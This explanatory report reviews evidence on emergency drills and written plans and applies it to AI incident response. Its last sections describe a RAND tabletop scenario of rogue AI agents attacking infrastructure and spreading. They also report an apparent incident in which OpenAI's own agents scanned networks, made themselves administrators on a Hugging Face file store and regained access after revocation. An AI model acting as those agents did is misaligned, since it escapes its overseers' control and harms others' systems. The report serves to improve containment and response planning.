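After a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena on May 22, 2017, researchers had a rare chance to study a real response. Health staff in the region had held two exercises that March. In Exercise Elsa, a tabletop, 108 people discussed an emergency with about 400 casualties. In Exercise Socrates, staff responded in real time to a fictional bombing and shooting at Manchester Airport with 187 casualties. Both exercises used a new plan that set in advance how many patients each hospital would receive.

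Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise felt better prepared by their training than the 50 who had not. But the two groups rated their own performance and their organization's coordination similarly, and were about equally clear about their roles. Nobody timed either group's work. The survey could have missed a real benefit, because staff who had taken part in an exercise also guided colleagues on the night.

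Interviews with 21 of the Manchester responders suggest one way the exercises saved time. The new plan set how many patients each hospital would take, so ambulance controllers did not have to call around asking who could take ten more. The plan was still unfinished in May, and one responder said managers would not have used it without the results of Socrates.

Of the 28 survey respondents who attended Socrates, 24 said it made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who attended the tabletop. The numbers are small and eight people attended both, but the answers suggest that practicing helped more than discussing. The study calls its findings "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response, which overstates what a survey of opinions can show.

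The fire service did much worse. Its crews took more than two hours to reach the Arena, partly because of poor communication with the police. A year earlier, an exercise called Winchester Accord had shown that the police duty officer could become overloaded and fail to keep the other emergency services informed. The public inquiry into the bombing found that the police had not corrected this weakness, and the same thing happened during the attack.

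### Drills with a stopwatch

Timed drills provide weaker evidence of improvement than the surveys. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) describes 50 drills, held in three rounds, in which New York City sent actors pretending to have symptoms of influenza or measles into community clinics unannounced. About 95% of the participants who gave feedback said the drill had made them better prepared. But among the 13 clinic networks in the analysis that took part more than once, the median change from one round to the next was zero minutes, both in the time taken to spot a possible infection and in the time taken to isolate the patient.

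Drills may still be useful despite this result. Organizers preferred to send the actors to a different clinic in the same network each time, so many of the staff in later rounds had probably not practiced. The study was also designed to detect an improvement of at least five minutes per round, but at their first drill these networks took a median of five minutes to spot the infection and another two to isolate the patient, which left little room for improvement.

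Staff did become more likely to hand over a mask at the first point of contact, from 47% in the first round to 75% in the last. Practice may not explain the rise, because more of the actors in the last round played patients with influenza symptoms, and staff were much more likely to give a mask to those patients than to patients with signs of measles.

The 2026 bird flu drills don't show an obvious gain in speed either. According to Kyaw and colleagues, the median time to isolation was 11 minutes, versus 8.5 minutes in earlier measles and MERS drills. The two rounds are hard to compare, though.

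Short, frequent practice may improve thoroughness more than speed. Baxter, Ahmed and Lee (2026), in *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents*, describe an American emergency department that held a seven-minute "disaster huddle" every week for 26 weeks. Staff completed more of the critical actions on a checklist but did not become significantly faster. Completing more actions in the same time is still useful in an AI incident, especially if the extra action is saving evidence or calling the cloud company. Baxter and colleagues judged 15 of the 17 studies they reviewed to have a high or very high risk of bias.

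### Emergency births

Maternity units are good places to test whether practice speeds up real responses, because they handle the same emergencies repeatedly and record response times. *Effect of in situ simulation training for emergency caesarean section* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two sites of one hospital in Hefei, China. From August 2020, staff at one site held regular drills in the actual delivery room, using a mannequin and the ward's alarm bells. The other site was similar in size, facilities and staffing but held no such drills.

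Over the next two years, the drilled site took an average of 8.1 minutes from the decision to operate to the delivery (26 cases), while the other site took 11.0 minutes (19 cases). Staff at the drilled site reached the first incision 3.5 minutes sooner on average, while the surgery from incision to delivery took just over two minutes at both sites. This suggests that the drills helped, because the time before the incision depends most on people arriving and knowing their jobs.

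The hospital did not choose the drilled site at random, and Wang and colleagues give no times from before the training, so that site may already have been faster. The averages for the two stages add up to 8.7 and 12.1 minutes, but the published totals are 8.1 and 11.0. By either set of totals, the drilled site was about three minutes faster.

*Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program*, a review and description of one training program, also cites a faster response after training. When the umbilical cord slipped out ahead of the baby, the time between diagnosis and delivery fell from 25 to 14.5 minutes. This is only a before-and-after comparison.

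In both cases, staff had practiced a well-defined procedure, and timing began only after someone had made the diagnosis or decided to operate. The evidence therefore covers only the time taken to carry out a decision. Wang and colleagues note that the time before the decision also matters a great deal and depends on the doctor's judgment.

AI developers could rehearse a few procedures that are just as well defined, such as stopping a model everywhere it runs or canceling a stolen password. This practice would not have helped on June 27, when OpenAI's staff chose to let the run continue.

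### Three rehearsals before the disaster

A large exercise may need new laws, money or equipment before it can speed up the next response. Three government exercises took place five months to three and a half years before a similar real emergency.

| Exercise and emergency | What participants found | Fixed in time | Not fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam, 2004; Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Floods would trap many people in New Orleans, including people without cars | Draft arrangements for rescue and medical care, which officials partly used | Transport out of the city |
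| Exercise Cygnus, 2016; COVID-19, 2020 | Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic, and care homes might be unable to take patients from hospitals | A draft emergency law and some planning for large numbers of deaths | Care capacity, and 14 of the 22 recommendations as a whole |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019; COVID-19, 2020 | US agencies disagreed about who was in charge, and masks and other supplies would run short | Little that the government has made public | Leadership and supplies |

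The **Hurricane Pam** exercise brought about 300 officials to Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for a week in July 2004. It was equally a planning workshop, in which participants drafted parts of a response plan. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then postponed follow-up work because it could not find about $15,000 for travel, according to a Senate investigation.

Thirteen months before Katrina, the planners had expected to need hundreds of buses, but there was still no working arrangement to provide them when the hurricane struck on the morning of Monday, August 29, 2005. FEMA did not ask the Department of Transportation for buses until early Wednesday, nearly two days later, and large numbers reached the Superdome, the stadium where thousands had taken shelter, only on Thursday.

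In October 2016, about 950 people spent three days in Exercise Cygnus responding to a fictional influenza pandemic already in its seventh week. The government later moved many of its emergency planners to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, and by June 2020 it had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes within a month, many without a COVID-19 test.

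Cygnus also led to the clearest saving of time in the three cases. After the exercise, officials drafted a pandemic bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. Ministers introduced the bill, more than 300 pages long, on March 19, and it became law six days later. Writing it from scratch would surely have taken much longer. But the draft did not make the lockdown start sooner, because the lockdown relied on the 1984 law.

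**Crimson Contagion** ended in August 2019 with a four-day functional exercise for 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals and companies. In the scenario, an influenza outbreak began in China and made 110 million Americans ill. Participants were unsure which agency led the response and how the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry in an emergency.

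The United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case in January 2020, about five months after the exercise ended. FEMA took over leading the federal response from the health department only in mid-March, and the president first used the Defense Production Act to order a company to make ventilators on March 27. The government could have settled in writing who would be in charge during those five months, though it could not have rebuilt the country's supply of masks in that time.

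All three cases are anecdotes, but in them governments were much better at finding problems than at fixing them. Each exercise's influence depended on whether people with other priorities later carried out its recommendations. An organization would do better to make someone responsible for each fix, then repeat the failed step to see whether it has become faster.

### What the AI exercises have tested

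The most detailed public account of an AI exercise is RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). It describes four tabletop exercises that began in spring 2025, part of a series called "Day After AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at every intellectual task.) In each two-hour session, participants played senior officials who had to advise the president. Of the 50 participants across the four sessions, 17 were current or former US government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations.

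In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when the government has learned that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun taking over factories.

Participants in every session first wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if the attacker was China, but to work with China to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. A duty officer could have advance permission to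 take some of these steps, since they don't depend on knowing who the attacker is.

The participants also doubted that the US government could shut down the affected machines. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, how to switch off only those, or how to coordinate quickly with the companies that owned them, some of which might be abroad. Some thought shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines. In one session, participants pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and internet networks they would need to organize a shutdown.

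These are useful questions for planners, but the players' doubts are opinions rather than test results. Smith and colleagues report no decision times, and nobody tried to switch off a real or simulated system. The scenario also skips the week in which investigators identify the attacker, the stage the players considered most important. OpenAI and Hugging Face took about a week to make the same kind of discovery in July.

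RAND plans further sessions in which participants may receive a prepared playbook or a better ability to identify the attacker. If RAND also recorded how long each group took to agree on an action, it could compare the times of groups with and without a playbook. The comparison would still cover only discussion, but no one has published one so far.

CISA held two AI tabletop exercises with companies, in June and September 2024, and drew on them to write its playbook on information sharing. The public accounts of these exercises cover how companies and agencies would exchange information during an incident. They do not report decision times or any test of a shutdown.

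AI companies now hold exercises too, but the publicly known ones are mainly about politics. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. They expect a public backlash and a push in Congress to shut AI down, and they mainly plan to educate members of Congress beforehand.

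OpenAI told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which sounds like a tabletop exercise. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may well run private technical drills, but nothing in Curi's account suggests that anyone timed a decision or stopped a running model. A company that expects a disaster has good reason to prepare for angry legislators, but that preparation would not help contain the disaster.

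In a useful shutdown drill, someone would tell the staff on call, without warning, to stop a particular model everywhere, including in training runs, tests and customer services. The response time would run from that order until a separate team had searched the company's machines and found no copy still running. To avoid cutting off customers, the company could start up a retired model and use that for the drill. The search could expose a forgotten checkpoint before an emergency.

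## Do written plans help or hinder when the crisis differs from the one planned for?

A plan for the wrong crisis can still save time if it leaves people with skills, contacts and powers that suit the real one. It wastes time if staff keep following it after it stops fitting, or if they drop it and have nothing to replace it. Disaster researchers have argued for decades about how to plan for events that nobody foresaw.

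### Structure or improvisation

One view is that detailed procedures and a clear chain of command save time, because nobody has to work out who decides what. *Command and control (C2)* (2006), a conference paper, recommends that emergency services adapt the model that armed forces have refined over centuries. It bases this recommendation on military experience rather than on a test in disasters.

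A medical experiment supports detailed procedures. In 2013, Arriaga and colleagues had 17 operating-room teams handle 106 simulated emergencies, some with written checklists and some from memory. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them. But the checklists covered the emergencies the teams faced, so the experiment shows only that a plan helps when it fits the crisis.

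The opposing view comes largely from the Disaster Research Center, an American group that has studied disasters since 1963. In *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, Quarantelli (1994) argues that officials often mistake a written plan for preparedness. He thinks the meetings, drills and agreements involved in planning matter more than the document. He recommends one general plan for all hazards, since warning people and treating the injured pose much the same problems in a flood as in a chemical spill. He says the plan should set out principles, because details go out of date and people don't read long plans.

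Quarantelli also rejects the military model, partly because so many organizations respond to a disaster. Canadian researchers counted 346 at a large fire near Nanticoke in 1990, too many for any commander to direct. Quarantelli wants planners to aim for coordination instead. In *Preparedness Planning*, his colleague Dynes (1995) also finds the military model inadequate, and he warns elsewhere that new laws and technology often make emergency planning more rigid.

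*Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* cites an even stronger claim, that an event requiring no improvisation is probably not a disaster. If so, disasters exceed the plan by definition, and it is more useful to ask how much people have to improvise and what they have to work with.

Quarantelli's principles draw on about four decades of field research, but he doesn't compare response times under general and detailed plans. He opposes strict control partly because most people behave sensibly in a disaster without orders, and that reasoning doesn't apply to a runaway AI agent. His advice on coordination applies better to the companies and governments that have to deal with the agent.

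He also considers an appropriate response more important than a quick one. Firefighters who rush at an unidentified chemical can turn a small accident into a large one, and ambulance crews who take everyone to the nearest hospital can overwhelm it. Waiting for good information does more harm when the threat multiplies, as copies of an agent might. A quick step that staff can easily undo, such as pausing a test, gives them time to find the appropriate response.

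### Plans that mainly reassure

Some plans have little chance of working in any crisis. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls them "fantasy documents" and argues that organizations use them mainly to persuade the public that a danger is under control.

Clarke thought of the term in Alaska while studying the response to the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The oil industry had claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons, somewhat less than the tanker lost. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* gives the planners' figures for a spill of 4,000 barrels, or 168,000 gallons. They expected crews to collect 1,000 barrels at sea and 1,500 on shore, another 1,400 to evaporate or disperse, and only 100 to escape the cleanup.

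The planners were therefore promising to recover 62.5% of the oil. Clarke would count 20% as a success and says nobody had ever managed that on open water. The planners had applied assumptions from small spills in sheltered water to a large spill. An AI company that promised to shut down a model everywhere within an hour would deserve the same suspicion if it had never tried to do so.

Guillén (2001) points out in his review of Clarke's book that Clarke wavers between claiming that such plans have no effect and claiming that they add to the danger by making organizations less watchful. Guillén suspects the second claim is right, but neither he nor Clarke measures the effect. Clarke does not reject all planning, and he describes disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm.

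### Britain's influenza plan

In 2020, Britain's only national pandemic strategy was one the health department had published in 2011 and never updated. It was about influenza, but officials thought they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the official COVID-19 inquiry, concluded in July 2024 that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*).

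The strategy prepared for the wrong virus. It also assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so it planned mainly to cope with the deaths. In its worst case, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die, which would have meant up to 837,500 deaths in 2020. Its target was for the country to be able to manage 210,000 to 315,000 deaths in as little as 15 weeks.

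Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger error than planning for influenza. He had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018, so he had an interest in blaming the people who wrote it. But some scientists agree with him. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, one said the plans were as unfit for influenza as for other viruses, and the statistician Thomas House said he saw little sense in the claim that Britain had prepared for the wrong disease. If they are right, the case is weaker evidence against planning for specific scenarios than it first appears, because the plan might have failed in a severe influenza pandemic too.

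Britain also had a more suitable method, but nobody had prepared to expand it. A health service program for rare and dangerous infections routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them. Hallett found that officials kept this program apart from pandemic planning, and she received no adequate explanation of why.

Ministers abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived and improvised a lockdown. The 1984 law gave them the power to do so, but the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that there were "no guidelines for when a lockdown should be implemented". The lack of guidelines may help explain why the lockdown came late, though Hallett does not estimate how much delay this caused.

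Sir Christopher Wormald, then the health department's top civil servant, said the department had been "overreliant on plans, period" and should build flexible capabilities instead. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, said detailed economic plans for every contingency would be impossible. Hallett accepts that no plan can cover everything, but wants officials to consider many scenarios and work out the costs and benefits of each possible measure beforehand. The inquiry's second report, in an extract reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), argues that considering more scenarios in advance lets leaders react faster. Woolhouse's evidence supports Hallett's view, because ministers had the power to impose a lockdown but lacked any prior thinking about when to use it.

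### What the government changed

In its January 2025 response, the UK government (2025) accepted that the country had been less prepared than it should have been. But *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reports that the government did not take up the proposal Hallett considered most important, an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness.

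The UK government replaced its 2011 pandemic strategy in March 2026. It is preparing response plans for the five main ways that diseases spread, and a catalogue of measures, from better ventilation to advice to stay at home, with their likely benefits and costs (UK government, 2026). It also intends to finish a draft "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" by March 2027. The draft influenza bill saved ministers time in 2020 but lacked some of the powers they needed. The new bill will be divided into modules so that ministers can choose the powers that suit the disease.

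This combines the two views, since officials prepare the measures in advance but choose among them only when they know the disease. The government also tested its arrangements in Exercise Pegasus, a national exercise with thousands of participants. The scenario was deliberately unlike previous pandemics, according to the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026). The exercise showed that local bodies in particular needed clearer guidance on who makes decisions.

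The plans may still disappoint in a real pandemic. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extends Clarke's idea to the reports that follow disasters. He thinks these reports often serve to prove that somebody has done something. A finished bill and a second exercise that went better than the first would be stronger evidence of change than the strategy.

### Clearing the skies on September 11

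On September 11, 2001, American air traffic controllers grounded all civilian flights without a written procedure for the situation. Hijackers flew planes into the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03 a.m. At about 9:25 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all takeoffs. At 9:42 staff at its command center learned that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager, then ordered every plane in the country to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 aircraft landed without an accident, and the sky was clear of civilian flights soon after noon.

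Sliney did not wait for anyone to invoke the government's Cold War procedure for closing the airspace, which was designed for an attack by enemy bombers. It provided for switching off navigation aids, which thousands of pilots looking for a runway might have needed.

The order was new, but controllers were used to the work it required because they divert planes around storms and closed airports all the time. The command center also already had direct lines to control facilities across the country. Sliney believed he had the authority to give the order, so he did not ask permission first.

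Staff had no such authority to call for fighter jets that same morning. Under the existing procedure for hijackings, a request had to pass through FAA headquarters and the Pentagon. The procedure was written for hijackings in which the plane would be easy to track, there would be time to consult, and the hijackers would want to land. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, called it "unsuited in every respect" to what happened.

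Controllers in Boston ignored the procedure and phoned the regional air defense center directly, which gave the military nine minutes' notice before the first crash. Controllers in Cleveland, who were tracking the fourth hijacked plane, asked the command center at 9:36 whether anyone had requested fighters. Staff there replied that people well above them had to decide. Nobody at headquarters had still made the request when the plane crashed 27 minutes later. An earlier call might not have helped, because the fighter pilots did not yet have permission to shoot down an airliner.

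Within half an hour, one office ordered every plane in the country to land but failed to get a request for help to the military. The staff improvised successfully where they could act on their own authority, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

### An emergency center lost and rebuilt

New York City's emergency operations center was on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center. Staff left on the morning of September 11, 2001, and the building collapsed late that afternoon. They worked from temporary sites, including the police academy, and within days had a much larger center running at Pier 92, a passenger ship terminal on the Hudson River. The pier was available partly because the city had planned to use it on September 12 for an exercise on handing out medicine after a biological attack.

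James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, then at the Disaster Research Center, studied the move and concluded that the city's emergency organization had survived the loss of its building. Staff knew one another and their own roles, and they could borrow equipment and people from neighboring communities, the state and the federal government.

Boat crews improvised as well. *Zombie Experts and Anarchy Imaginaries* reports that a makeshift fleet carried more than 500,000 people away from Manhattan in nine hours. The crews already knew the harbor, and the Coast Guard could reach them by radio.

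| Improvised response | Existing skills | Existing contacts | Existing powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British lockdown, 2020 | Drafting emergency law | Scientists who already advised ministers | The public health law of 1984 |
| Clearing US airspace, 2001 | Diverting planes in bad weather | Direct lines between control facilities | Sliney's authority over air traffic |
| New York's emergency center, 2001 | Staff knew their roles | City, state and federal agencies | The city's control of its own emergency operations |

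The table supports Quarantelli's point that relationships and practice can outlast a particular plan. But these cases are anecdotes, and people are more likely to study and celebrate improvisation that worked. Nobody knows how many responders made things worse by improvising that day.

### Noticing that the plan does not fit

Simulators allow fairer comparisons because every team faces the same crisis. In 2009 Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller reported on 14 nuclear control-room crews that dealt with a simulated emergency. The better-performing crews used fewer, shorter and simpler patterns of interaction, which the researchers took as a sign that these crews were relying less on standard routines. The study had only 14 crews and didn't randomly assign them to a way of working, so it can't show that flexibility caused the better results.

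David Mendonça and William Wallace have used simulations and records of real disasters to study how emergency responders improvise. They divide improvisation into two tasks. Responders must first recognize that no planned procedure fits, then put together a new one from what they know, quickly enough to use it. A team that is good at the second task can still lose hours on the first. Neither task is easy, even for professionals. *Twenty Challenges in Incident Planning*, based on observations of 50 disaster exercises, lists 20 parts of planning during an emergency that managers find especially hard or do badly.

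An invented example shows why the first task matters. Suppose containment takes 10 hours without any plan. A detailed plan cuts this to 2 hours if it fits, but staff who follow it in the wrong crisis need 13. General permission to take a few emergency steps leads to containment in 5 hours in either case. If the detailed plan fits a share m of incidents, the average time with it is

2m + 13(1 − m) = 13 − 11m hours.

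The detailed plan then beats having no plan if it fits more than 27% of incidents, but it beats general permission only if it fits more than 73%. If staff have both, and need only half an hour to notice that the plan doesn't fit before falling back on general permission, the average becomes 2m + 5.5(1 − m). Adding the detailed plan is then worthwhile if it fits more than about 14% of incidents. A company can therefore benefit from detailed plans even for fairly unlikely incidents, as long as its staff quickly notice when a plan doesn't fit.

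### Authorizing actions instead of scenarios

The general permission in this example is a compromise between the two views. An organization authorizes a few actions in advance, such as isolating a system, pausing an activity, revoking access and preserving evidence, without tying them to one cause. Staff can then act before they know whether the cause is a thief, a software fault or a runaway agent.

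| Action | Use in many kinds of incident | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a system | Cuts off an intruder and an agent alike | Responders or customers may need the system |
| Pause an activity | Prevents new damage during the investigation | Other copies may keep running |
| Revoke access | Makes stolen passwords useless | An intruder may be able to create new ones |
| Preserve evidence | Lets investigators find the cause later | Copying takes time, and logs may contain secrets |

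Broad permission is easier to misuse than narrow permission. Officials in India, for example, justified internet shutdowns by repeating the words "public safety". Limits on scope and duration reduce this danger, and a plan can set them without naming a scenario.

A vague trigger can also make people hesitate. Staff who are allowed to act in a "serious" incident have to decide what counts as serious, and they may wait for a superior to agree. Britain's experience in 2020 suggests that a wide power without guidance can go unused for too long. The best triggers describe something staff can observe, whatever the cause. For example, "an agent has contacted a computer outside its test" fits many scenarios and an engineer can check it in minutes, while "an agent is misaligned" might take weeks to establish.

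### An incident between categories

OpenAI faced this problem in July. It wrote in its report on the attack on Hugging Face that agents' behavior does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories" (OpenAI). Security teams look for intruders, but these agents were OpenAI's own, and safety teams, which study how models behave, do not usually watch for network scans.

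The June 27 alert fell between these categories, which may help explain why staff let the run continue. In a test of hacking skill, an agent that probes a network can appear to be doing its job. On July 5 responders found an unauthorized administrator account on the company file store, a familiar sign of a break-in. They took the system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials that day. The evidence was stronger by then, but the incident had also become one that security staff knew how to handle.

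The July 5 response included three of the four actions in the table, but it did not keep the agents contained, because staff had aimed these measures at the file store rather than at the agents' behavior. Staff who have permission to isolate, revoke and preserve still need people who understand the cause to work out what to isolate, and OpenAI now expects to need specialists in alignment, safety, security and model training.

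The agents that made themselves administrators again on July 19 could issue new credentials whenever they needed them, so revoking access has to include replacing the keys that create credentials.

OpenAI's new decision rights cover actions rather than scenarios, so the person on call should not have to decide whether an event is a safety or a security matter before stopping it. The 30-minute rule also helps because it applies even to a problem no one has classified yet.

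OpenAI could prepare for incidents that its triggers miss by borrowing the idea behind Exercise Pegasus and drilling its staff on an event that the playbook does not cover. The organizers would measure how long the team took to notice that no procedure fit, and then to pause the right thing.
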